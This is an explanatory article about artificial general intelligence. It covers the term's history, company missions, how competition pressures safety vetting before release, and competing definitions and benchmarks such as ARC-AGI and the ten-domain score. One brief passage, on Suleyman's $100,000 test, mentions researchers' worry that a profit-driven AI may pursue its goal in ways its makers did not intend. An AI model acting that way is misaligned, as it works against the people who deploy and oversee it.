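# Artificial general intelligence as a goal of AI developers: what it means, how multimodal systems pursue it, and how the race affects vetting before release

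## What is artificial general intelligence, and who is trying to build it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies have named it as their goal, but they define it differently, and some now prefer another term.

People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which does one kind of task. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Many early researchers had expected that a machine would need something like human intelligence to win at chess. OpenAI (2015) observed in the post announcing its founding that the solutions to such tasks turned out to be much less general than people had hoped. For chess, the solution was to search through a huge number of moves.

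There are degrees between narrow and general AI. According to Google DeepMind, a London laboratory formerly called DeepMind, one of its early programs learned 49 Atari video games using only the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. Today's chatbots are much more general, since a single system can translate a contract, debug a program and describe a photograph. That kind of generality already exists, but the harder part of the definition is "about as capable as people".

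*Taking a responsible path to AGI*, written for Google DeepMind by Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), gives nearly the same definition: AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a stricter definition in its briefing *AGI*: AI that could take over nearly all non-physical work at an expert's standard, including projects that last for months. Superintelligence, the level beyond AGI, is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

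### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper about war that Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant AI that matches or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can do almost any job in "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise call for a human mind. His test was whether a system could replace a person at running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, whether or not it was conscious. He thought that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because even a machine that only equalled a person would work without tiring, and its owners could copy it without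 putting each copy through twenty years of education.

Most of Gubrud's paper is a warning about arms races. He argued that roughly equal rivals would feel pressure to begin a build-up first, and above all not to be caught behind. He made this case mainly for self-replicating factories, but added that advanced AI could lead to much the same dilemmas by itself. The industrial and military side of his definition has since faded. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the definition in its short history of the term without the words "industrial or military".

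Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and the term that companies use today has a separate origin. In the early 2000s the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on how to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and above. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would start arguments. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the main alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, when someone pointed it out to him. Accounts differ on the dates. Goertzel puts the exchange in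 about 2002 and the book in 2005, while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001 and 2007.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term became popular among researchers who were frustrated with projects like Deep Blue and wanted to return to the original aim of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" because it divided researchers into those doing important work and those wasting their time on small problems. She adds that some of the supposedly small problems, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped the whole field advance. DeepMind's history supports her point, since the company set out to build general AI and spent much of its first decade on games.

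### From a book title to a company mission

Legg took the idea into business in 2010, when he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In *From academia to industry*, Legg describes their vision as the creation of "artificial agents with general intelligence". This was an unusual goal to announce at the time. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes Hassabis on a stage near San Francisco that August, pausing before he said "AGI" in a sentence about different approaches to building it. Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, later called AI in 2010 "a very unfashionable area". Investors including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk still backed the company, and Google bought it in 2014.

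The following year, Thiel and Musk also backed OpenAI, a non-profit research company that Musk co-chaired with Sam Altman. In its founding post of December 2015, OpenAI wrote of advancing "digital intelligence" and of "human-level AI", which in the extreme case would match people on virtually every intellectual task, but did not use the term AGI. It promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The software developer Simon Willison has traced changes to the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings, and the 2016 version that Willison reproduces still refers to digital intelligence and to helping the world build safe AI technology.

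OpenAI made AGI central to its mission in 2018, when it published its Charter. The mission was now to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on economic output, while DeepMind's is based on mental ability, and the difference matters a good deal when people try to measure progress. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

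By then OpenAI had published a newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which keeps the mission almost word for word but uses the abbreviation AGI only twice, compared with twelve times in the shorter Charter. Euronews (2026) took this as a sign that OpenAI now cares less about AGI and more about getting its technology to as many people as possible. The emphasis has shifted that way, but the company's ambition is at least as great as it was in 2018. Altman describes the goal as putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible, and warns against a future in which a few companies control superintelligence.

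OpenAI drew more criticism for another deletion, that of safety from its mission statement. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the statement in nine years of the company's tax filings, and found that the latest version no longer mentions safety. On its own, this proves little about how the company behaves, and Altman does write in *Our principles*, though only briefly, that OpenAI needs to make safe systems and keep working on technical alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. The company itself has changed more tangibly, and little remains of an organisation free from the need to earn a return. After its recent restructuring, according to Fortune, the non-profit foundation holds a 26% stake in the business and Microsoft holds 27%.

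Google DeepMind has been steadier in its language. In November 2026, its website still described "ultimately artificial general intelligence (AGI)" as a technology that could transform history. In a profile relayed by Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis summed up his plan as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else". Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded him as head of the laboratory in August 2026. In an interview reported in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said that AGI remains the guiding ambition but conceded that it has no universally agreed definition.

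Other developers have joined them, though not all use the term AGI. METR lists xAI, Musk's later AI company, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that have said they intend to build AGI. Alibaba, the Chinese internet group behind the Qwen models, made AGI its stated priority in 2025. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, mostly avoids the term. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI" because he thinks AGI has become too associated with science fiction and hype. His goal is not obviously more modest, since Free Press Journal cites a January 2025 remark of his about AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks". Meta and Microsoft have adopted a more ambitious term, "superintelligence". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke of building general intelligence in 2024 but had switched to "personal superintelligence"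 by mid-2025. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team later that year under Suleyman, the third of DeepMind's founders.

So the term "AGI" has become a poor guide to which companies are in the race, because a company can drop it from its publicity and keep training the same kind of system for the same purpose.

### How a frontier model reaches the public

In practice, these companies build and sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known families. Developers take each new model through roughly the same stages on the way to release, though the stages overlap and their order varies.

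Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous collection of text, and often images, sound and video, and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The model takes in and produces all of this as tokens, such as pieces of words or coded patches of an image. Pretraining a frontier model uses many specialised chips for weeks or months. The pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions, because it has only learned to continue whatever it receives.

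Post-training makes the model useful. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, then rewards it for answers that human raters, other models or automatic checks score highly. At this stage developers also train models to work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a computer. An agent can book a flight as well as suggest one. To do this it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. Burnell and colleagues note that how intelligent a model seems depends partly on its harness, and they recommend testing the whole system rather than the model alone. If a developer adds new tools after the tests, the released system is therefore partly untested.

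Vetting is all the testing and review that a developer does, or lets others do, before releasing a model. Testers check whether the model can do dangerous things, such as help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and they deliberately try to make it misbehave. The developer compares the results with its safety framework, the rules it has published on which capabilities require which safeguards. It usually reports the results in a document called a system card.

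Meanwhile, the company may already be using the model internally. Internal use often starts before vetting is complete, because the developer's engineers want the best tool available, and outsiders may learn of it only later, if at all. Some models are then released to selected customers or outside testers. A general release makes the model available to anyone who opens the app or pays for access. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded copies, the company cannot recall them, though it can still withdraw the version that runs on its own computers.

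OpenAI has long argued that releasing models is a way to learn about safety. Under what Altman calls "iterative deployment", society adapts to each new level of capability and the developer learns from what happens. He traces the idea to GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI hesitated to publish because it feared the effects, a worry he now considers misplaced. The approach makes sense because no laboratory can imagine everything that millions of users will try. It works best for faults that are visible and reversible, and offers much less protection against a model that helps one user do something catastrophic. Altman says it is not meant to be OpenAI's only safety strategy.

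### The pressure on vetting

Vetting is the easiest of these stages to shorten. Customers notice the weaker model that results when a developer cuts pretraining or post-training short, but cutting vetting short gives the developer the same model sooner, and nobody outside the company can see the difference on launch day. Testing also has no natural end, because another week might always reveal another fault.

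Customers reward the company that is ahead. Kavukcuoglu, explaining the early success of a new Gemini model in November 2026, said that people "were prepared to move to different platforms" when they saw something that worked better. Mint reports that Google had released four new versions of Gemini in recent months, and that its parent company, Alphabet, would spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and other initiatives in 2026. Spending on that scale makes delay expensive. But phone and car makers also compete for customers, and such competition becomes a race in the stricter sense only when finishing first brings an extra prize. The pursuit of AGI may add that prize if the first company to achieve it can expect a lead that the others never close.

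In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stretch before AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another project that shared its values and concern for safety came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping that project. *Our principles* contains no such promise. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Neither document settles what happens while several companies believe they are close to AGI and none is willing to stand aside. Does competing to build AGI shorten the time developers spend on vetting more than ordinary commercial rivalry would?

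## How is AGI defined and measured?

OpenAI promised in its Charter to help a rival that came close to AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Any estimate of that chance would depend on what counts as AGI. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) guessed that 100 AI experts would give 100 related but different definitions.

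Most definitions compare a machine with people, so they must specify which people, which tasks, and who judges the result. In the best-known early proposal, Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The only task is conversation, and the judge's opinion determines the result. Morris and colleagues consider this too weak a test of AGI because it often shows only how easy it is to fool people, and because language models already pass some versions of it.

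The phrase "human level" does not settle these questions. People vary widely in ability, education and access to tools. *The Relativity of AGI*, a paper from January 2026, adds that there is no agreed set of tasks and no agreed way to combine abilities, and concludes that "human-level" is only "a sociological comparison", not a definition. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* notes that ability has many dimensions, so an AI that matches people in some will be far ahead in others and far behind in the rest. These objections are fair, but they apply more to vague comparisons than to comparison itself, because a definition can name its reference group and its tasks.

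### Economic value

The Charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman's newer statement of principles doesn't define the term, so the Charter's definition is still the one to examine. Morris and colleagues credit it for leaving open how a system works and for using economic value, which people already measure.

It is less clear which humans OpenAI had in mind. Morris and colleagues read the definition as requiring performance close to that of the top 1% of skilled adults. Expert surveys often use a less demanding version, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces to Müller and Bostrom: AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

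It is also unclear which tasks count. "Most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, and a system that did all office work but no physical work might meet the definition by one of these measures and not by another. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. The value of work also changes over time. Once machines do a job cheaply, its price tends to fall, so automated work may come to make up a smaller share of the economy.

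Morris and colleagues raise two objections to defining AGI by economic value. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. And economic value appears only after someone puts a system to work, which law or custom may prevent even when the system is capable enough. The second objection is weak against the Charter's wording, because a system can outperform people in a trial before anyone employs it. It is stronger against definitions based on earnings, such as the $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues note in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that a narrow product like the iPhone can also earn billions.

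Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, proposed an economic test with an unusually clear criterion. An AI receives $100,000 and must turn it into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues like the test's focus on a complex real-world task, but warn that a system whose only goal is profit may pursue it in ways its makers did not intend.

OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test, comes closer to ordinary employment. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. This lets people who know the work judge models against the economic definition of AGI. But a job is more than a set of separate tasks, because it also involves working out what needs doing.

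### A formula for intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, also tried to define intelligence without referring to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter described it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They chose such a broad measure, according to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), because they considered human intelligence "far too limited" a standard. Their formula is:

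Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the system under test, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, from a coin-guessing game to a detailed virtual city. V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, a measure of the environment's complexity. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that needs a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. The sum of the weighted rewards is Υ, the system's universal intelligence.

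Nobody can compute this number. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no general method exists for finding K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no method can always identify which ones.

The formula still depends on human judgment, because a person has to choose the programming language in which to measure K. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that this choice can change the results so much that the measure is "entirely subjective". The formula also gives almost no weight to any one realistic setting, such as an office, because simulating it takes a very long program.

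Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition rather than a working test. Legg and Joel Veness later built an approximation that generates short random programs, treats each as an environment and averages a system's rewards across them. It worked for comparing simple learning algorithms, but developers do not use it to rate frontier models. Legg's later work on AGI returned to comparing systems with people.

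### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. A developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough practice data or building in enough knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue. Chollet is interested in how efficiently a learner acquires skill, which a test of skill alone doesn't measure. Two students can get the same exam mark even if one mastered the subject in ten hours and the other needed a thousand.

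He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In his formal version, a system earns more credit for a task the further it must go beyond what it has already seen, and less the more built-in knowledge and practice it needed.

The test he designed on this principle, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow, and draw the "after" grid for a new case. Solvers need only ideas that children acquire early, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The puzzles use different rules, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret so that memorising the published ones is not enough. A computer checks each answer cell by cell.

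ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has puzzles in which several rules interact. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces still grids with simple games that come without instructions. The player must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends partly on how many actions an AI takes compared with people. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, says the games involve novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, as do the real tasks agents face. ARC Prize records each AI run together with the model's written reasoning. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, its staff wrote a winning strategy for each game and had coding assistants search the records for where the model's reasoning departed from it.

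One objection to ARC-AGI is that it covers a small part of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues place this kind of abstract puzzle inside one of their ten domains, and Chollet agrees that solving ARC-AGI would not by itself prove that a system is AGI. He has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On that view, replacing a test once models master it is part of the method, so a high score may not stay impressive for long. A score can also depend heavily on the harness. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

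*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* objects to using humans as a reference point at all, because people are specialised too. Chollet concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. His test is useful for finding abilities that people have and machines lack, but of little use for assessing abilities that people lack.

### Levels of performance and generality

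Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, replaced the single threshold for AGI with a scale. They rate how well a system does a task (performance) separately from how many kinds of task it can do (generality). The table uses their examples from 2023.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
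| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None yet |

Above the first level, a system is compared with adults who have the skill in question. Its English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To reach a given level of AGI, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and recognising when to ask for help. It does not have to perform physical tasks. Morris and colleagues say that "Competent AGI" best matches many earlier ideas of AGI.

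Separating generality from performance helps resolve some disputes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss almost anything and handle many kinds of tasks. Morris and colleagues accepted that the models were general, but replied that a system that is not reliably correct does not perform well enough to count as AGI. They rated the models of September 2023 "Competent" at short essays and simple programming, but "Emerging" overall.

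The scale measures what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, and users may get less out of the system in practice. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only "Competent" for ordinary users because good instructions for it were hard to write.

They did not supply a test. They thought choosing the tasks was too complex, and needed too many perspectives, for one team to settle, and that any list would need regular additions. They also did not set the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people also fail at some things. Showing that a system falls short is easier, because a critic only has to find several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

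Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that this scale still treats generality as all or nothing. Their alternative, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), has five levels of generality, the highest being a system that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. Morris and colleagues had left room for such a refinement by calling it an open question what share of tasks a system must be able to do to count as general.

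Until someone specifies which tasks to test, placing a newer model on the scale is a matter of opinion. The consultancy Forrester gave its opinion in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, published soon after GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026. Someone who included more tasks that current models do poorly could reasonably disagree.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that psychologists have studied general intelligence for more than a century, but that AI researchers have argued about it largely without using that work. Hendrycks and colleagues based their whole framework on this psychological research. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and divide those abilities according to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

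The theory comes from statistical analysis of how people's scores on many different tests rise and fall together. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory, co-wrote the paper.

The framework has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

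| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Researchers call an uneven profile like GPT-5's "jagged". The model got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories or avoiding invented facts. Testers check memory with questions such as what happened in a film the user showed the system last weekend. One sample question on invented facts is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and a good answer points out that there was no such campaign.

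People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, so a single score is a reasonable summary of their ability. A single score has become a weaker summary for AI models. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that one underlying factor accounted for 92% of the variation in model scores across four benchmarks in 2023–2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering.

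Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers often use a system's strengths to make up for its weaknesses, which they call a "capability contortion". For example, a system that cannot form lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text at the start of each session, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. They say these workarounds create an illusion of generality, and that rereading becomes impractical when a task takes days or weeks.

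If an assistant saves notes and uses them correctly a week later, it is hard to say why that should not count as memory. The essay *Continual Learning* accepts that skilful use of an external store would be real progress on memory storage as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, but argues that learning also requires the system to generalise from its experiences and adapt. Whether external notes count as memory directly affects GPT-5's score, since memory storage is the domain in which it had the most room to improve.

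The "well-educated adult" used as the standard is an ideal. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 points represents someone highly proficient in every domain, not simply someone with a college degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short. The tasks leave out physical skills, and the examples are in English. Anyone may grade a model by hand, using the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train for one fixed set of questions, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

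*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework by Hendrycks and colleagues with one important safeguard. Psychologists drew up the list of broad abilities beforehand, so nobody can quietly drop the ones on which a favoured model does badly. The paper also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether a system passes if it performs well only when a person prompts it.

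Human tests may not measure the same things in machines as they do in people. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reports that language models' rankings on human psychological tests did not predict their rankings on matching practical tasks, and that for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This casts serious doubt on questionnaires, but less on tests of arithmetic or recall, which are much closer to the tasks themselves.

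The score also depends on how the domains are weighted. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an earlier list by McGrew in which storing and retrieving long-term memories count as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined the two and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61 instead of 57. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

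Scores for newer models are missing. An August 2026 copy of the framework's website lists only the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues first reported for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still relies on the original table. GPT-5's score of 57 therefore measures a 2025 model and does not show how far the systems of late 2026 are from AGI.

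### How the averaging rule changes the score

Adding up ten equally weighted domains amounts to taking their arithmetic mean, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this overstates generality, because a mind that cannot form memories is impaired however good its mathematics is. He uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

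The s values are the domain scores, n is the number of domains, and p controls how much strong domains can compensate for weak ones, with lower values allowing less compensation. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals.

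A system that scores 60 in nine domains and 5 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 60 + 5) / 10 = 54.5. Its geometric mean is about 47, and its harmonic mean is 10 / (9/60 + 1/5), or about 29.

| Profile | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 60, one at 5 | 54.5 | 46.8 | 28.6 |
| Weak domain rises from 5 to 30 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 54.5 |
| One strong domain rises from 60 to 85 | 57.0 | 48.5 | 29.0 |

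Under the arithmetic mean, the score rises by the same amount whichever domain the developer improves. Under the harmonic mean, fixing the weak domain nearly doubles the score, while improving a strong one barely changes it. The choice of mean therefore affects which domains a developer has reason to work on and how close to AGI its system appears.

Fourati's own measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. By that measure, GPT-5 scores 24 instead of 58 (the total in the copy of the scores he used), and GPT-4 scores 7 instead of 27. He notes that 24 is closer than 58 to the 18% that the strongest version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, since the two scales measure different things and the scores could easily be similar by coincidence.

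The score of 24 also depends on how he treats zeros. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces it with a millionth of full marks. If he had used one point out of 100 instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 36. No tester could distinguish between those two values, so the exact figure means little. The general criticism still holds, and Hendrycks and colleagues had largely conceded it in advance. They warned that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90 in total and still be badly impaired, and they recommended publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

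### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of separate scores with no overall score. They say earlier tests, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

Their framework lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Executive functions include planning and holding back unsuitable responses. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Learning and memory are separate, so a system that stores facts well but never improves with experience would show a weakness in learning.

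The procedure has three stages:

- Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be secret, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
- A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
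- For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

A system that scores below the median person in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. One that scores above the median in all ten faculties does at least as well as half the sample in each. Even a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability. Burnell and colleagues also want testers to report how uncertain each score is, since a model can give very different results when it repeats the same task.

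This definition specifies which people AI is compared with more precisely than the others do, and sets a lower standard than most. The secondary-school graduates in the sample need no particular skill in the task, unlike the skilled adults in *Levels of AGI*. *Keep the Future Human* sets a much higher standard for "full" AGI, the level of top human experts in essentially every cognitive task, and acknowledges that no human would meet it. A system could therefore qualify as AGI under one of these definitions but fall far short under another.

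Burnell and colleagues advise testing a model together with its tools, which complicates the comparison with people. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. They offer no general solution beyond judging each test individually and giving the human participants the same tools.

The ten-faculty framework leaves out some important qualities. It would measure speed separately because speed depends partly on hardware, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score. It also treats a system's tendencies separately, such as how willing it is to take risks and how well its behaviour fits human values. A model could match people in all ten faculties and still be unsafe to release, so a profile of its faculties cannot replace tests of how it behaves in the setting where people will use it.

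The framework is still a plan, and the three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published describe imaginary systems. The team considers existing benchmarks insufficient for scoring real systems, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. It says it is working with academic researchers on secret tests to fill those gaps.

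## Has AGI been reached, and who decides?

By December 2026, several prominent people had announced that AGI was here, and others equally prominent had denied it. No person or body has the authority to settle the matter. The AGI Society, a scholarly association with its own conference and journal, reports in its review *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that there is no generally accepted test. For nearly seven years, however, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave the term legal force, and the two companies had to agree on who would decide whether AGI had been reached.

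### The claims that it has arrived

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that AGI has been reached. Their fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, and Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they had discussed the question at length over the previous year. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are already "artificial systems that are generally intelligent". They begin with Turing's 1950 paper and argue that today's systems would have satisfied him. They argue that AI can do many of the clever things people do and that the best systems can handle more than one kind of problem. They also warn against holding machines to needlessly human standards.

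*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply published soon afterwards, objects that the four switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they meant the same thing. This matters because a system can be general without being as capable as people, which is why Morris and colleagues rate generality and capability separately.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, thinks generality is enough for AGI. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He reasons that a system cannot predict the next word well without learning a great deal about the world, so one that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Musser points out that language and reasoning are separable in people, who may still do mathematics or play chess after losing language through brain damage. Agüera y Arcas replies that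 language models have no such clean separation. If he is right, AGI arrived several years ago, not with any recent launch.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on "about this time", and perhaps on this model, as when AGI was created. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he added, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. That spring, in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he had still described AGI as something text models were going to reach.

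Brockman was giving his own opinion. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI did not claim in its launch materials to have reached AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more guarded than Brockman in his own post. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, interprets the post as making clear that OpenAI has not yet reached AGI.

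Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, declaring days after the launch that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026). But Huang had already dated AGI to March, according to Tom's Hardware, and if he was right then, Astra cannot have brought it about. AGI Society found that neither he nor Brockman had given a definition, test or threshold.

In November Elon Musk went further and declared that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem about prime numbers. Musk's post named no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). If other mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be a remarkable achievement, but in only one field.

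People can also easily credit one system with the achievements of several. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the argument and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The result is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it is not evidence that Astra is AGI.

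### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the argument about Astra concerns its results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of simple games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the two harnesses let Astra keep different amounts of its own thinking from one move to the next.

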